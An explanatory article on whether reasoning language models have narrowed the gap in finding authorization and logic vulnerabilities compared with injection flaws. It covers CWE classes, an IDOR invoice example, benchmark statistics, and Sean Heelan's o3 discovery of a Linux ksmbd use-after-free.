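# Whether reasoning models narrow the gap on logic and authorization vulnerabilities

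## What logic and authorization vulnerabilities are, and what reasoning models changed

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owners did not intend, such as read another customer's records or take control of the server. Engineers have long used automatic tools to search for vulnerabilities, and in the last few years they have also used language models. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, find many more vulnerabilities than earlier language models. It is less clear whether they are better at finding every kind. Some vulnerabilities follow a familiar pattern in code, and a reader who knows the pattern can spot them without knowing what the program is for. Others break a rule that the code may never state, such as a rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

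A *logic vulnerability* is a security flaw in which code runs without technical error but breaks a rule the program should enforce. An *authorization vulnerability*, also called broken access control, is a logic vulnerability in which the program fails to check, or wrongly checks, whether a user may perform an action. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains several standard security catalogs, distinguishes authorization, which determines what a user may access, from authentication, which verifies who the user is. An attacker who exploits an authorization flaw has often logged in legitimately with their own account.

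MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities in software and hardware. MITRE's *About CWE* describes it as a community effort with partners in government, industry and academia. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies a single flaw in a single product, as OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

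### What settles a case

To understand which vulnerabilities language models can find, it helps more to sort them by the evidence that proves they are real than by cause or damage, which is how security people usually sort them.

In a *source-to-sink vulnerability*, untrusted input travels from where it enters the program (the source) to an operation where it can do harm (the sink). SQL injection (CWE-89) is the standard example; SQL is the language programs use to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes a program that builds a query by pasting in whatever the user typed as an item name, next to a condition that limits the results to items the user owns. A user who types `name' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's items. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) has the same structure, but the sink is a web page, and the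 attacker's text runs as a script in another person's browser. To prove such a flaw, an analyst shows that the path exists and that nothing along it neutralizes the input.

Memory-safety flaws arise in languages such as C, where the programmer reserves and releases memory by hand. One such flaw is *use-after-free* (CWE-416), in which a program uses memory it has already released. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, the program frees a block of memory when an error occurs and a few lines later passes the same block to a logging function. An illegal memory access during a run proves that the flaw exists. To find one, engineers can compile the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that inserts memory checks, and then run it on large numbers of generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The tool reports when the program uses freed memory, so engineers don't need to know what the program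 is for.

A logic or authorization flaw offers no such proof. The program receives a request, finds a record and sends it back, without running any input as code or accessing memory illegally. Proving the flaw requires a rule about who may do what and a demonstration that the program breaks it. The rule is often harder to obtain, because a program's security policy, as MITRE puts it, "is generally implicit" and is found in the code as a whole or in the programmers' assumptions. Researchers call such a rule an *invariant*, something that should hold whenever the program runs.

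Memory-safety flaws can still be hard to find. MITRE classes use-after-free as the result of an earlier mistake, such as a race between two threads or confusion over which part of the program frees the memory, and tracing that mistake can take long, careful thought. But an input that triggers the illegal access proves the flaw exists. With an authorization check, two engineers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there is a vulnerability, because they disagree about what the owner wanted.

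The table lists the CWE numbers that recur in research on language models, with their ranks in MITRE's annual list, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

| CWE number | Name | Kind of flaw | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Cross-site scripting | Source-to-sink | 1 |
| 89 | SQL injection | Source-to-sink | 2 |
| 862 | Missing Authorization | Authorization | 4 |
| 416 | Use After Free | Memory safety | 7 |
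| 863 | Incorrect Authorization | Authorization | 17 |
| 284 | Improper Access Control | Authorization (umbrella entry) | 19 |
| 639 | Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | Authorization | 24 |

Missing Authorization ranked ninth a year earlier, and CWE-639 ranked thirtieth. MITRE also counts how many flaws of each type appear in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It counts fourteen for use-after-free and five for the four authorization entries combined.

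### One endpoint in three versions

CWE-639 is better known as *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR: a user changes an identifier in a request and reaches somebody else's data. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), by a company that sells a code-scanning tool, illustrates it with an endpoint that returns invoices. (An endpoint is an address at which a web application answers requests.) Reduced to its essentials, the endpoint looks like this:

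```
show_invoice(org_id, invoice_id):     # both numbers come from the web address
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    return invoice
```

Suppose Mara works for organization 7, and invoice 1041 belongs to organization 9. Mara logs in, opens one of her own invoices at `/organization/7/invoice/1040`, changes the last number to 1041, and reads organization 9's invoice. The function looks up the invoice and returns it without checking that it belongs to Mara's organization. This is a *missing-check flaw*, because the vulnerability comes from an absent protection rather than from an incorrect line of code.

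A developer notices and adds a check that the invoice belongs to the organization:

```
show_invoice(org_id, invoice_id):
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.org_id != org_id: refuse
    return invoice
```

Mara's request now fails because invoice 1041 does not belong to organization 7. But she can change the organization number in the URL. When she requests `/organization/9/invoice/1041`, the check passes because the invoice belongs to organization 9, and she reads it as before. The function checks whether the invoice belongs to the organization in the URL, but not whether Mara is allowed to see that organization's invoices. A reviewer who skims the function could mistake this for a permission check, because it compares organizations and refuses the request if they don't match.

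The repair brings in a fact that Mara does not control, namely who has logged in:

```
show_invoice(org_id, invoice_id):
    user = logged_in_user()
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if org_id not in user.organizations: refuse
    if invoice.org_id != org_id: refuse
    return invoice
```

The function needs both checks. With only the membership check, Mara could repeat her original request. She is a member of organization 7, so the program would let her through and then fetch invoice 1041 without checking whose it is. Even the repaired function is correct only under a particular rule. If the company decides that only people with the role of "owner" may see invoices, the unchanged function becomes vulnerable again.

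If the application is instead a register where a city publishes its suppliers' invoices, the function with no checks is correct, and the one with both checks has a bug that keeps citizens from public records. Semgrep makes the same point with two nearly identical endpoints that return a user's details. One returns home addresses and passport numbers and is a textbook IDOR. The other returns only a username and an email address, which is not a flaw if the application treats those as public.

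Missing checks also occur outside web applications. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes one in libvirt, a C library for managing virtual machines. A public function set how long libvirt waits for a reply from software inside a virtual machine. It lacked the one line that rejects callers with read-only access, so a read-only client could set the waiting time to zero and cause a denial of service. A reader could find the flaw only by comparing the function with similar ones that have the line, and with how libvirt treats read-only connections elsewhere.

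### Why static analysis follows flows and misses intent

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and they find source-to-sink flaws mainly through taint tracking. The tool marks every value from outside the program as tainted, carries the mark through assignments and function calls, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a dangerous operation without being made safe. This works because the sources, sinks and safe treatments are much the same from one program to the next. For example, pasting raw input into a database query is dangerous in both a banking application and a recipe site. The tools still make mistakes, such as failing to detect that a program validates its input, but MITRE judges that they can often detect SQL injection.

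On the invoice endpoint, the same technique finds a flow from the web address to a database lookup in all three versions, including the safe one. Flagging every such flow would flag a large share of the endpoints in an ordinary web application, since they fetch the record the user asked for. A stricter rule might require a comparison between the record and the request, and the second version would satisfy it. A rule that requires a comparison with the logged-in user would be right for a private billing system but wrong for the city's register.

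A single line of code can have both an injection flaw and an authorization flaw. MITRE gives the example of a program that looks up a message by a number stored in a cookie. Converting the value to an integer removes the SQL injection, but if the program serves several users with separate mailboxes, it may still need to check that the reader is allowed to see that message. Data-flow analysis cannot determine whether that check is needed.

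MITRE's *CWE-862* rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis against missing authorization as "Limited". Tools can recognize widely used permission libraries and configuration files, but they have difficulty with custom authorization schemes. They also raise false alarms about functions that are intentionally open to everyone. *CWE-863*, which covers authorization checks that exist but work incorrectly, gives the same rating and adds that even a tool taught to recognize a custom scheme may be unable to tell whether an attacker can get around it.

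MITRE's *CWE-639* rates static analysis "High" for detecting IDOR, which is classified under CWE-863. Its explanation is a general description of source-to-sink search, identical to the one in the use-after-free entry, and claims only that tools find "some instances". The entry's own example is hard to reconcile with a high rating. It is another invoice lookup, which is safe from SQL injection but doesn't check who is asking. The developer relied on the application's menu to list only the user's own invoices, but an attacker can bypass the menu.

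Semgrep lists what a reviewer must know to judge a possible IDOR: whether user input selects an internal object, whether the object is private, whether the program verifies access to it, and whether it applies the right roles. Static tools can often determine the first, but the others depend on what the application is for. A static tool lacks this information, but a developer who knows the policy can supply it as a custom rule, which the tool will then enforce on every endpoint. Writing these rules takes an expert and has to be repeated for each application.

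Classification has the same problem. The invoice endpoint with no checks fits the definition of Missing Authorization, but it also matches MITRE's example for CWE-639, which is a subtype of *Incorrect* Authorization. Broken business rules unrelated to permissions, such as a discount code that works twice, have no general CWE number, because MITRE prohibits assigning its *CWE Grouping* on business logic errors to real vulnerabilities. *Business logic vulnerability*, from the web security foundation OWASP, distinguishes business logic flaws from broken or missing access control, whereas Armillotta and colleagues count access control among the logic vulnerabilities. The broader usage suits the question of evidence better, since identifying either kind of flaw requires someone to know the rule.

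This affects research because many benchmarks take their categories from the CWE labels in the US National Vulnerability Database. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities with the advisories, patches and code behind them. Only 49.7% of the labels exactly matched the type the evidence supported. Most of the disagreements were defensible, but 3.63% of all labels contradicted the evidence. The comparison relied on an automated classifier that picked the right type in 85 of 100 test cases, so some of the mismatch is probably the classifier's own error. However, the team reviewed the contradictory labels by hand and confirmed 434 mistakes, and confusion between access control and identity was one of six recurring patterns. A benchmark score for CWE-862 therefore covers a somewhat mixed set of vulnerabilities.

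### Language models in 2024

Unlike a taint tracker, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about invoices, customers and permissions, so it can guess from the word "invoice" alone that an invoice is private. In 2024, however, most researchers thought that language models were poor at finding vulnerabilities unaided. They usually tested a model by giving it one function and asking whether it was vulnerable. PrimeVul, a benchmark from March 2024, includes pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. GPT-4 did little better than chance when it had to judge both members of a pair correctly. A model that gives the same verdict before and after the repair is probably reacting to the code's general appearance. Such benchmarks consisted largely of C and C++ functions, so they offered little evidence about authorization in web applications.

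Security teams mostly used models to support other tools, by explaining alarms or writing the small programs that fuzzers need. But in June 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, argued that the usual tests underestimated the models, which needed room to reason, tools for exploring code, and a way to verify suspected flaws. That November, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release.

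### Reasoning models and scaffolds

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Earlier models could also produce intermediate steps if a user asked for them, but the training was new. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, an automatic grader checks the final answers, and training makes the chains of steps that ended in correct answers more likely. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For mathematics, simple rules compared the model's answer with the known one, and for programming, the grader ran the code against tests. No one has to write out worked solutions for the model to learn from. Habits such as trying a second approach or rechecking a doubtful step become more frequent because they more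 often end in correct answers.

A reasoning model also uses more computation on each answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so a chain of ten thousand tokens takes far more computation than a one-line verdict, and later steps can build on earlier ones. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%.

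Reasoning ought to help with the second version of the invoice endpoint. A model that answers at once may see a comparison and a refusal and call the function safe. A model that works through a request from Mara can try both numbers and notice that she controls each of them. This is deduction from the code, and it resembles the mathematics and programming on which these models train. Longer reasoning may also improve a model's guess about whether the invoices are meant to be private, but the answer is not in the function, and a guess about the owner's intentions is harder to grade than a sum.

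The membership check might also be in another file. Many web frameworks let developers attach permission checks in a central configuration, so a function with no visible check can still be protected. A model given only the function cannot deduce this, however long it reasons. Whether it sees the other file depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that selects the code it sees, gives it tools and checks its answers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general-purpose scaffolds that let a model search a project and open any file. Semgrep describes its tests of these two agents as having "no scaffolding", meaning that it added only a simple prompt. More specialized scaffolds do much of the analysis themselves. The one that Armillotta and colleagues built picks out the functions most likely to matter for security, supplies the code each one calls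 and a summary of the whole project, and compares each suspected vulnerability with how similar code in the project behaves.

Models and scaffolds improved over the same years, so comparing a chatbot's verdict on one function in 2024 with an agent's search of a whole repository in 2026 mixes the effects of better models and better scaffolds. Big Sleep, for example, found the SQLite flaw before Google had released any reasoning model, using tools that included a code browser and a debugger.

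## How to tell whether the gap has narrowed

A model's *recall* is the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports. The gap is recall on familiar classes, such as SQL injection, minus recall on logic and authorization classes. The gap has narrowed if it is smaller for a newer model than for an older one.

### An invented example

Suppose an older model finds 40% of the injection flaws in a test set and 5% of the authorization flaws, and a newer model finds 80% and 20%. The gap has widened from 35 to 60 percentage points, even though recall on authorization quadrupled while recall on injection only doubled. Other ways of comparing the two classes give different answers:

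| Comparison of injection with authorization | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in recall | 35 points | 60 points | Widens |
| Ratio of recall | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Narrows |
| Ratio of the odds of finding a flaw | 12.7 to 1 | 16 to 1 | Widens |
| Ratio of miss rates (authorization to injection) | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Widens |

The odds are the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it, so 80% recall means odds of 4 to 1. The miss rate, which is the share of flaws the model fails to find, fell by two thirds for injection, from 60% to 20%, but only from 95% to 80% for authorization.

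The same problem comes up in public health. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that a study reporting only differences or only ratios can bias readers' judgments about whether an inequality is growing, and notes that reviews usually recommend giving both. For vulnerabilities, the difference is more practical because it translates into flaws left in the code. A ratio can exaggerate the progress of a model that started near zero, since going from 1% to 4% is also a quadrupling. But once a model finds nearly every injection flaw in a benchmark, any further progress on authorization must narrow the difference, so both recall figures should be reported with it.

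### Why precision cannot stand in for recall

*Precision* is the share of a model's reports that are real vulnerabilities, and it can move in the opposite direction from recall. If an application has 20 authorization flaws, a model that makes 5 reports and gets 4 right has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. A model that makes 50 reports and gets 15 right has a precision of 30% and a recall of 75%. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had higher recall than Codex 5.3 (92% against 82%) but lower precision (70% against 85%).

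Recall alone can also mislead. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, had near-perfect recall on SQL injection because it labeled almost every sample vulnerable, including 99% of the safe ones. A benchmark therefore also needs safe code. One solution is to score *pair-correctness*, the share of pairs of vulnerable and patched code in which the model classifies both versions correctly.

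When researchers run a model on a live application, they can check each report by hand and calculate precision. They can't calculate recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the application contains. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) acknowledges that with real applications "we can't accurately measure false negatives". The post's "true positive rate" is precision, although statisticians normally use the term for recall.

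Precision also depends on how common a flaw is. Suppose a detector catches half of all flaws and wrongly flags 5% of safe endpoints. In an application with 1,000 endpoints, 100 of them flawed, it makes 50 correct reports and 45 false ones, a precision of 53%. If only 10 are flawed, it makes 5 correct reports and about 50 false ones, and precision drops to 9%. So if a project's developers have removed most of its SQL injection flaws but not its authorization flaws, a detector that is equally good at finding both will look much better at authorization.

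Benchmarks built from known flaws have the opposite limitation. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested models on 95 published vulnerabilities. Every test case was vulnerable code, so they could measure recall but not precision. Their employer, the security company AISLE, had found all 95 with its language-model analyzer. Flaws that such analyzers always miss can't get into the benchmark. If many of those are authorization flaws that depend on unwritten rules, the benchmark will make the gap look smaller than it is.

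### What ten examples can establish

Even a benchmark with hundreds of flaws may contain only ten or so of a particular class. If a model finds two of ten authorization flaws, the usual 95% confidence interval for its recall is −5% to 45%, calculated as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured recall and *n* is the number of flaws. If the model finds none, the interval has no width at all, even though ten flaws are too few to establish that its recall is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which this formula usually gave error bars that were too narrow on small test sets. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent.

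If a model finds two of ten flaws, the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 6% to 51%. If it finds none of the ten, the interval runs from 0% to 28%, so it might still be able to find a quarter of such flaws. With 20 found out of 100, the interval shrinks to between 13% and 29%. A large benchmark doesn't help if it contains few flaws of the class being studied, because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, each sub-task needs its own calculation.

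Comparing two models flaw by flaw on the same set accounts for some flaws being harder to find than others, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it. With few flaws, though, a difference between the models can still be due to chance. Suppose the older model finds one of ten flaws, and the newer one finds that flaw and three more. If the two were equally good, each flaw that only one of them found would be equally likely to favor either, so all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). The newer model would have to find six extra flaws, and miss none that the older one found, before that probability fell below 5%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

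A change in the gap is even harder to establish, because it combines four recall figures. In the invented example, the gap widened by 25 points. If the four figures are treated as independent, the margin of error on that change is roughly 15 points either way with 100 flaws in each class, and nearly 50 points with ten in each.

Simecek and colleagues ran each model four times under identical conditions. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at least once, it missed the same flaw in at least one other run. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how often a model finds those particular flaws, but they add no information about other flaws in the class, so ten runs on ten flaws are not equivalent to one run on a hundred.

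### What the class labels hide

Mislabeled flaws usually make the gap look smaller. If a share *m* of the flaws labeled as authorization flaws are of other kinds that the model finds as easily as injection, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m*). If a fifth of the labels are wrong in this way, a true gap of 60 points is measured as 48.

Nong and colleagues' audit of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) suggests that outright labeling errors are much rarer than that. Their system judged that 3.0% of labels in the authorization family contradicted the evidence, against 2.1% in the family that includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting. At that rate, a 60-point gap would shrink by at most about two points. Of the labeling mistakes the team confirmed by hand, 15.3% confused kinds of access-control failure, most often authentication with authorization. In one case,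 CVE-2024-25618, an application let people log in through outside identity providers and attached each login to any existing account with the same email address, so an attacker could take over someone else's account. NVD labeled this as missing authentication, but the provider did authenticate the user, and the flaw was in how the application linked that identity to an account.

Imprecise labels are a bigger problem. NVD's label exactly matched the type chosen by the audit's classifier for 82% of the vulnerabilities in the injection family, but for only 18% in the authorization family. Not all of these mismatches are labeling errors. In 51% of the authorization cases, a second language model that refereed the disagreements sided with NVD, so the low match rate partly reflects how hard it is for a language model to tell one kind of authorization flaw from another. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready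 for Cybersecurity?* likewise lists Missing Authorization (CWE-862) and Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863) among the pairs that models confuse. If a benchmark gives credit only for the exact CWE number, it will count some authorization flaws as missed even though the model found them, and the gap will look too large.

A correct label can also cover very different mistakes. In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, a study of applications that let AI models make quick decisions, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that CWE-863 applies both to an overly broad list of exceptions that skips a required check and to a program that accepts a model's verdict where a human must approve. In the invoice endpoint, too, tracing Mara's request through the code exposes one kind of flaw but can't expose a breach of an unwritten rule, such as one that only owners may see invoices. A score for the whole class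 averages over both kinds.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Better *general reasoning* would raise recall on every class. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts this idea into mathematical form: each model has a single capability number, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between them. Simecek and colleagues apply a similar model to individual vulnerabilities:

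log-odds of detection = average level + strength of the model − difficulty of the flaw

A stronger model adds the same amount to the log-odds of every flaw, which means that it multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the invented example, the odds on injection rose sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. A sixfold rise for authorization, from 1:19 to 6:19, would give a recall of 24%. The newer model reached 20%, so a uniform improvement would account for most of the widening. Another sixfold rise in both classes would take injection to 96% and authorization from 24% to 65%, and the gap would fall to 31 points. The gap can therefore widen and later narrow while the model improves equally at everything. (The calculation assumes that all flaws within a class are equally hard.)

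Models may not have a single ability to find vulnerabilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the possibility that each benchmark measures a separate ability, so that progress on one implies nothing about another. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, AISLE's researchers fitted a statistical model with three dimensions of ability to results from 50 language models. For HoF-Bench they assumed one dimension, because four runs per flaw gave them too little data to separate several. The HoF-Bench model is therefore a useful baseline, but it isn't evidence that finding injection flaws and finding authorization flaws are the same skill.

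If models rely on *familiar patterns*, gains will stay with the classes that are common in their training data. The odds on injection should then rise by a larger factor than the odds on authorization, even when the model can see all the relevant code. Within authorization, textbook cases such as an invoice number in a web address should improve before unusual ones. Performance should also drop when researchers rename functions to remove hints, or use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind for smaller models. It tested several on assigning flaws to broad families, and the best model got 61% right on one dataset. But the best score was only 24% when every family counted equally, because the models kept choosing a few frequent families. *DREA* (2026) suggests that authorization might suffer because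 missing checks don't leave the visible cues in code that source-to-sink flaws do.

The remaining possibility is *missing information*. The model may be able to recognize the flaw but lack the file with the permission check, the rule the code breaks, or an *oracle*, which is an automatic test of whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, recall should jump when the same model receives what it lacked, and a newer model without that information should gain little. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that none of the 151 vulnerable functions it examined could be identified as vulnerable without context from outside the function.

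But some of those functions had buffer overflows or other memory-safety flaws, so authorization flaws aren't the only ones that require looking at other files. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a function in PJSIP, a communications library, that reads one character from memory. Whether the read is safe depends on the size of a buffer defined elsewhere and on what the calling function has already done, both of which an agent can look up, unlike an unwritten rule.

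Adding code doesn't reliably help either. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), models did best overall without extra code from related functions. *ChainVul* (2026) traced each flaw to its root cause to choose which code to supply. Where that code added to what was in the patch, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 7.5–13.0%. A fair test of the missing-information explanation has to supply the specific fact the model needs, because more code may only distract it.

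### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

To compare an older model with a newer one, researchers would need to test both on the same flaws and patched versions, with the same scaffold, tools, budget and number of runs, and grade the reports in the same way. The flaws would need to have been disclosed after both models' training data ends. The vulnerability classes also need to be comparable. Simecek and colleagues found that programming language explained more than twice as much of the variation in difficulty as vulnerability class did. Among authorization and authentication flaws alone, an average of 8.1 of their ten models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 3.0 for each C flaw. If a benchmark takes its authorization flaws from web applications and its memory-safety flaws from C libraries, the gap it measures between the two classes is partly a difference between languages.

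*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) comes close to this design. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in the same scaffold with the same reasoning effort. Of the flaws that only one model found, the newer model found 58 and the older one found four, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The largest gains were on integer overflows, a familiar kind of arithmetic error, and on logic errors. This fits a general improvement better than one confined to familiar patterns. But both models received the same information, so the comparison can't show how much either would have gained from knowing the rules.

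Researchers could test each model with and without written rules for who may do what. If missing information is the main obstacle, the older model with the rules should beat the newer model without them. If the obstacle is reliance on familiar patterns, both models should do worse on authorization flaws than on other vulnerabilities even with the rules. A further condition could add an oracle that logs in as two different users and checks whether one can read the other's data. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to repeat the test on one underlying model before and after its reasoning training, because successive releases usually differ in many other ways.

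## The Linux ksmbd flaw found with o3 and what it shows

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw is a use-after-free, a type of memory-safety flaw. But finding it requires understanding how two network connections can share one login, which seems closer to the understanding needed to find logic flaws.

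The flaw is in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that serves files over a network using the SMB protocol. Heelan had been searching ksmbd for vulnerabilities by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, Heelan used one of the flaws from that search as a quick test of the model.

### Two flaws in the same user record

When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session with a pointer (a variable that stores a memory address) to a record describing the user. Both flaws involve that record.

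Heelan's test case was CVE-2025-37778, the "Kerberos flaw". Kerberos is a network login system, and a client that already has a valid session may use it to authenticate again. Simplified, the code does this:

```
authenticate_with_kerberos(session, request):
    if session is already valid:
        free(session.user)
    result = check_login(session, request)   # may store a new user record
    if result is an error: return error
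```

The programmer apparently assumed that the login check would always store a new record, or that no code would use the old one after a failure. Both assumptions are false, because if the check fails early, `session.user` still points to the freed memory, and the calling function then reads it. The official description, which the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces, classifies the flaw as CWE-416, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

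Heelan considered this a moderately hard case. A reader must work out how the session became valid, notice the paths through the login check that store no new record, and find the code elsewhere that later uses the record. Heelan could have explained all of it to a colleague in ten minutes.

The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, is in the code that handles a request to log off:

```
log_off(connection, session):
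    wait until this connection has no other requests running
    mark the session as expired
    free(session.user)
    session.user = NULL
```

Before freeing the user record, this function waits for running requests to finish, but only those on the connection that asked to log off. It then sets the pointer to NULL, meaning that it points to nothing. Version 3 of SMB lets a client open a second connection and bind it to an existing session, so a request on that connection may still be using the record when `log_off` frees it. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives the example of a second connection that is asking to bind to the session at that moment.

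ksmbd protects the session itself from this problem with a reference count, a running total of how many threads are using an object, so that the program frees it only when the total reaches zero. The user record has no such count. The logoff flaw is therefore a missing-check flaw, like the one in the invoice endpoint without checks.

### What o3 received

Heelan sent o3 a prompt through OpenAI's API and read the output. The model had no tools, so it couldn't open other files, run the code or test a suspected flaw.

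The prompt contained the code that handles session setup and the functions it calls, to a depth of three calls. Heelan added the code that receives requests, passes them to the right handler and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. Heelan wanted a selection rule that an automated tool could follow, since giving a model only the relevant functions would prove little. But Heelan chose a depth of three because it was enough to include everything needed to understand the Kerberos flaw, which only someone who already knew the flaw could have known. A model that missed the flaw would still have had the relevant code.

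The prompt also narrowed the search. In instructions published in *o3_finds_cve-2025-37899*, Heelan told the model to look for "dangling pointers that lead to use-after-free vulnerabilities", trace each path from the point where a request enters the program, and work out how an attacker could satisfy every condition along the way. Heelan also told it to report nothing rather than something hypothetical. Heelan compared writing these instructions to saying a prayer, and had not tested whether any of the wording helped.

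In a separate background note, Heelan explained what ksmbd does and which parts of the system an attacker can reach. He mentioned that ksmbd starts new threads to handle connections and that "concurrent processing is possible", but not that two connections can share a session.

### Results

Heelan ran this prompt 100 times with o3 and 100 times with each of two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Heelan also ran o3 100 times on a larger input of about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, which included the handlers for every SMB command instead of session setup alone. The table shows how many runs found the Kerberos flaw, with Wilson intervals calculated from Heelan's counts.

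| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the flaw, of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 | 4–15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 | 1–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 | 0–4% |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 | 0.2–5% |

Chance could easily have produced the difference between o3 and Sonnet 3.7, which Heelan describes as a two- to threefold improvement. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.7 in 3 of 100. If the models were equally good, 11 successes would split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Heelan would have needed about 325 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 8% and 3%.

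The difference between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally likely to find the flaw, a split of 8 to 0 would occur 0.7% of the time. Sonnet 3.7 falls in between, and its three successes don't reliably distinguish it from either of the others. These results cover only the Kerberos flaw, so they can't establish how the models compare on use-after-free flaws in general. Heelan had found other flaws in ksmbd and promised to report o3's performance on them in a later post.

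It is also unclear how much the comparison shows about reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 reasons at length before answering only if the user turns that mode on. Heelan noted that its reports read like a stream of thought, whereas o3's read like a bug report written by a person. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* suggested that Heelan had probably left the mode off, which would have forced Sonnet to mix its thinking with its answer. If so, only o3 reasoned before answering, but the two models also came from different companies and differed in their training data and probably their size.

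The published breakdown of o3's 100 runs adds up to 102. Heelan reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug, and that "the remaining 28 reports" were false positives. Most likely, the first two figures count runs and the third counts reports, and a couple of runs produced more than one report. Outsiders can't check this because Heelan published only one sample report from each of two models. The discrepancy has little effect on o3's precision, which was 22% with 28 false reports and would have been 24% with 26.

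Giving the model more code made it worse at finding the Kerberos flaw. The number of runs that found it fell from 8 to 1, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. Models released a year later had similar trouble with long inputs. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that several of them were given an entire file containing a known flaw, and none found it. But Heelan's larger input also included the code for logging off, and while reading the output of those runs, Heelan found a report of a use-after-free in `log_off` that didn't match any known flaw.

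Heelan's post doesn't give the number of runs that reported the new flaw. Willison's widely read summary, which has the same title as the post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, puts it at one in 100, but in Heelan's post that figure is for the Kerberos flaw. Heelan estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50, which would fit two useful reports in 100 runs, one for each flaw, although the post doesn't explain the calculation.

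o3's discovery of the new flaw shows what the model could do in May 2025. But Heelan reports no results for the Claude models on the larger input, so the experiment doesn't show that an older model would have missed the flaw.

### Is it a logic flaw?

To explain the logoff flaw, o3 had to combine facts from different parts of the program. One function lets a second connection bind to a session, another waits for only one connection to become idle, and a third counts references to the session but not to the user record. None of these is a mistake by itself. Together they break the rule that ksmbd must not free a user record while any connection is using it, and the prompt did not state that rule. o3's report named the missing wait and the missing reference count and described the order of events that would cause the error.

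`log_off` also lacks the usual sign of a use-after-free, a freed pointer that is never cleared. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts general safety rules from past patches and gives them to a model as guidance. One of its examples of a broken rule is "using freed memory without nullification". The Kerberos code breaks that rule, but `log_off` follows it by clearing the pointer on the next line. A model that only checked whether each freed pointer is cleared would have classified `log_off` as safe.

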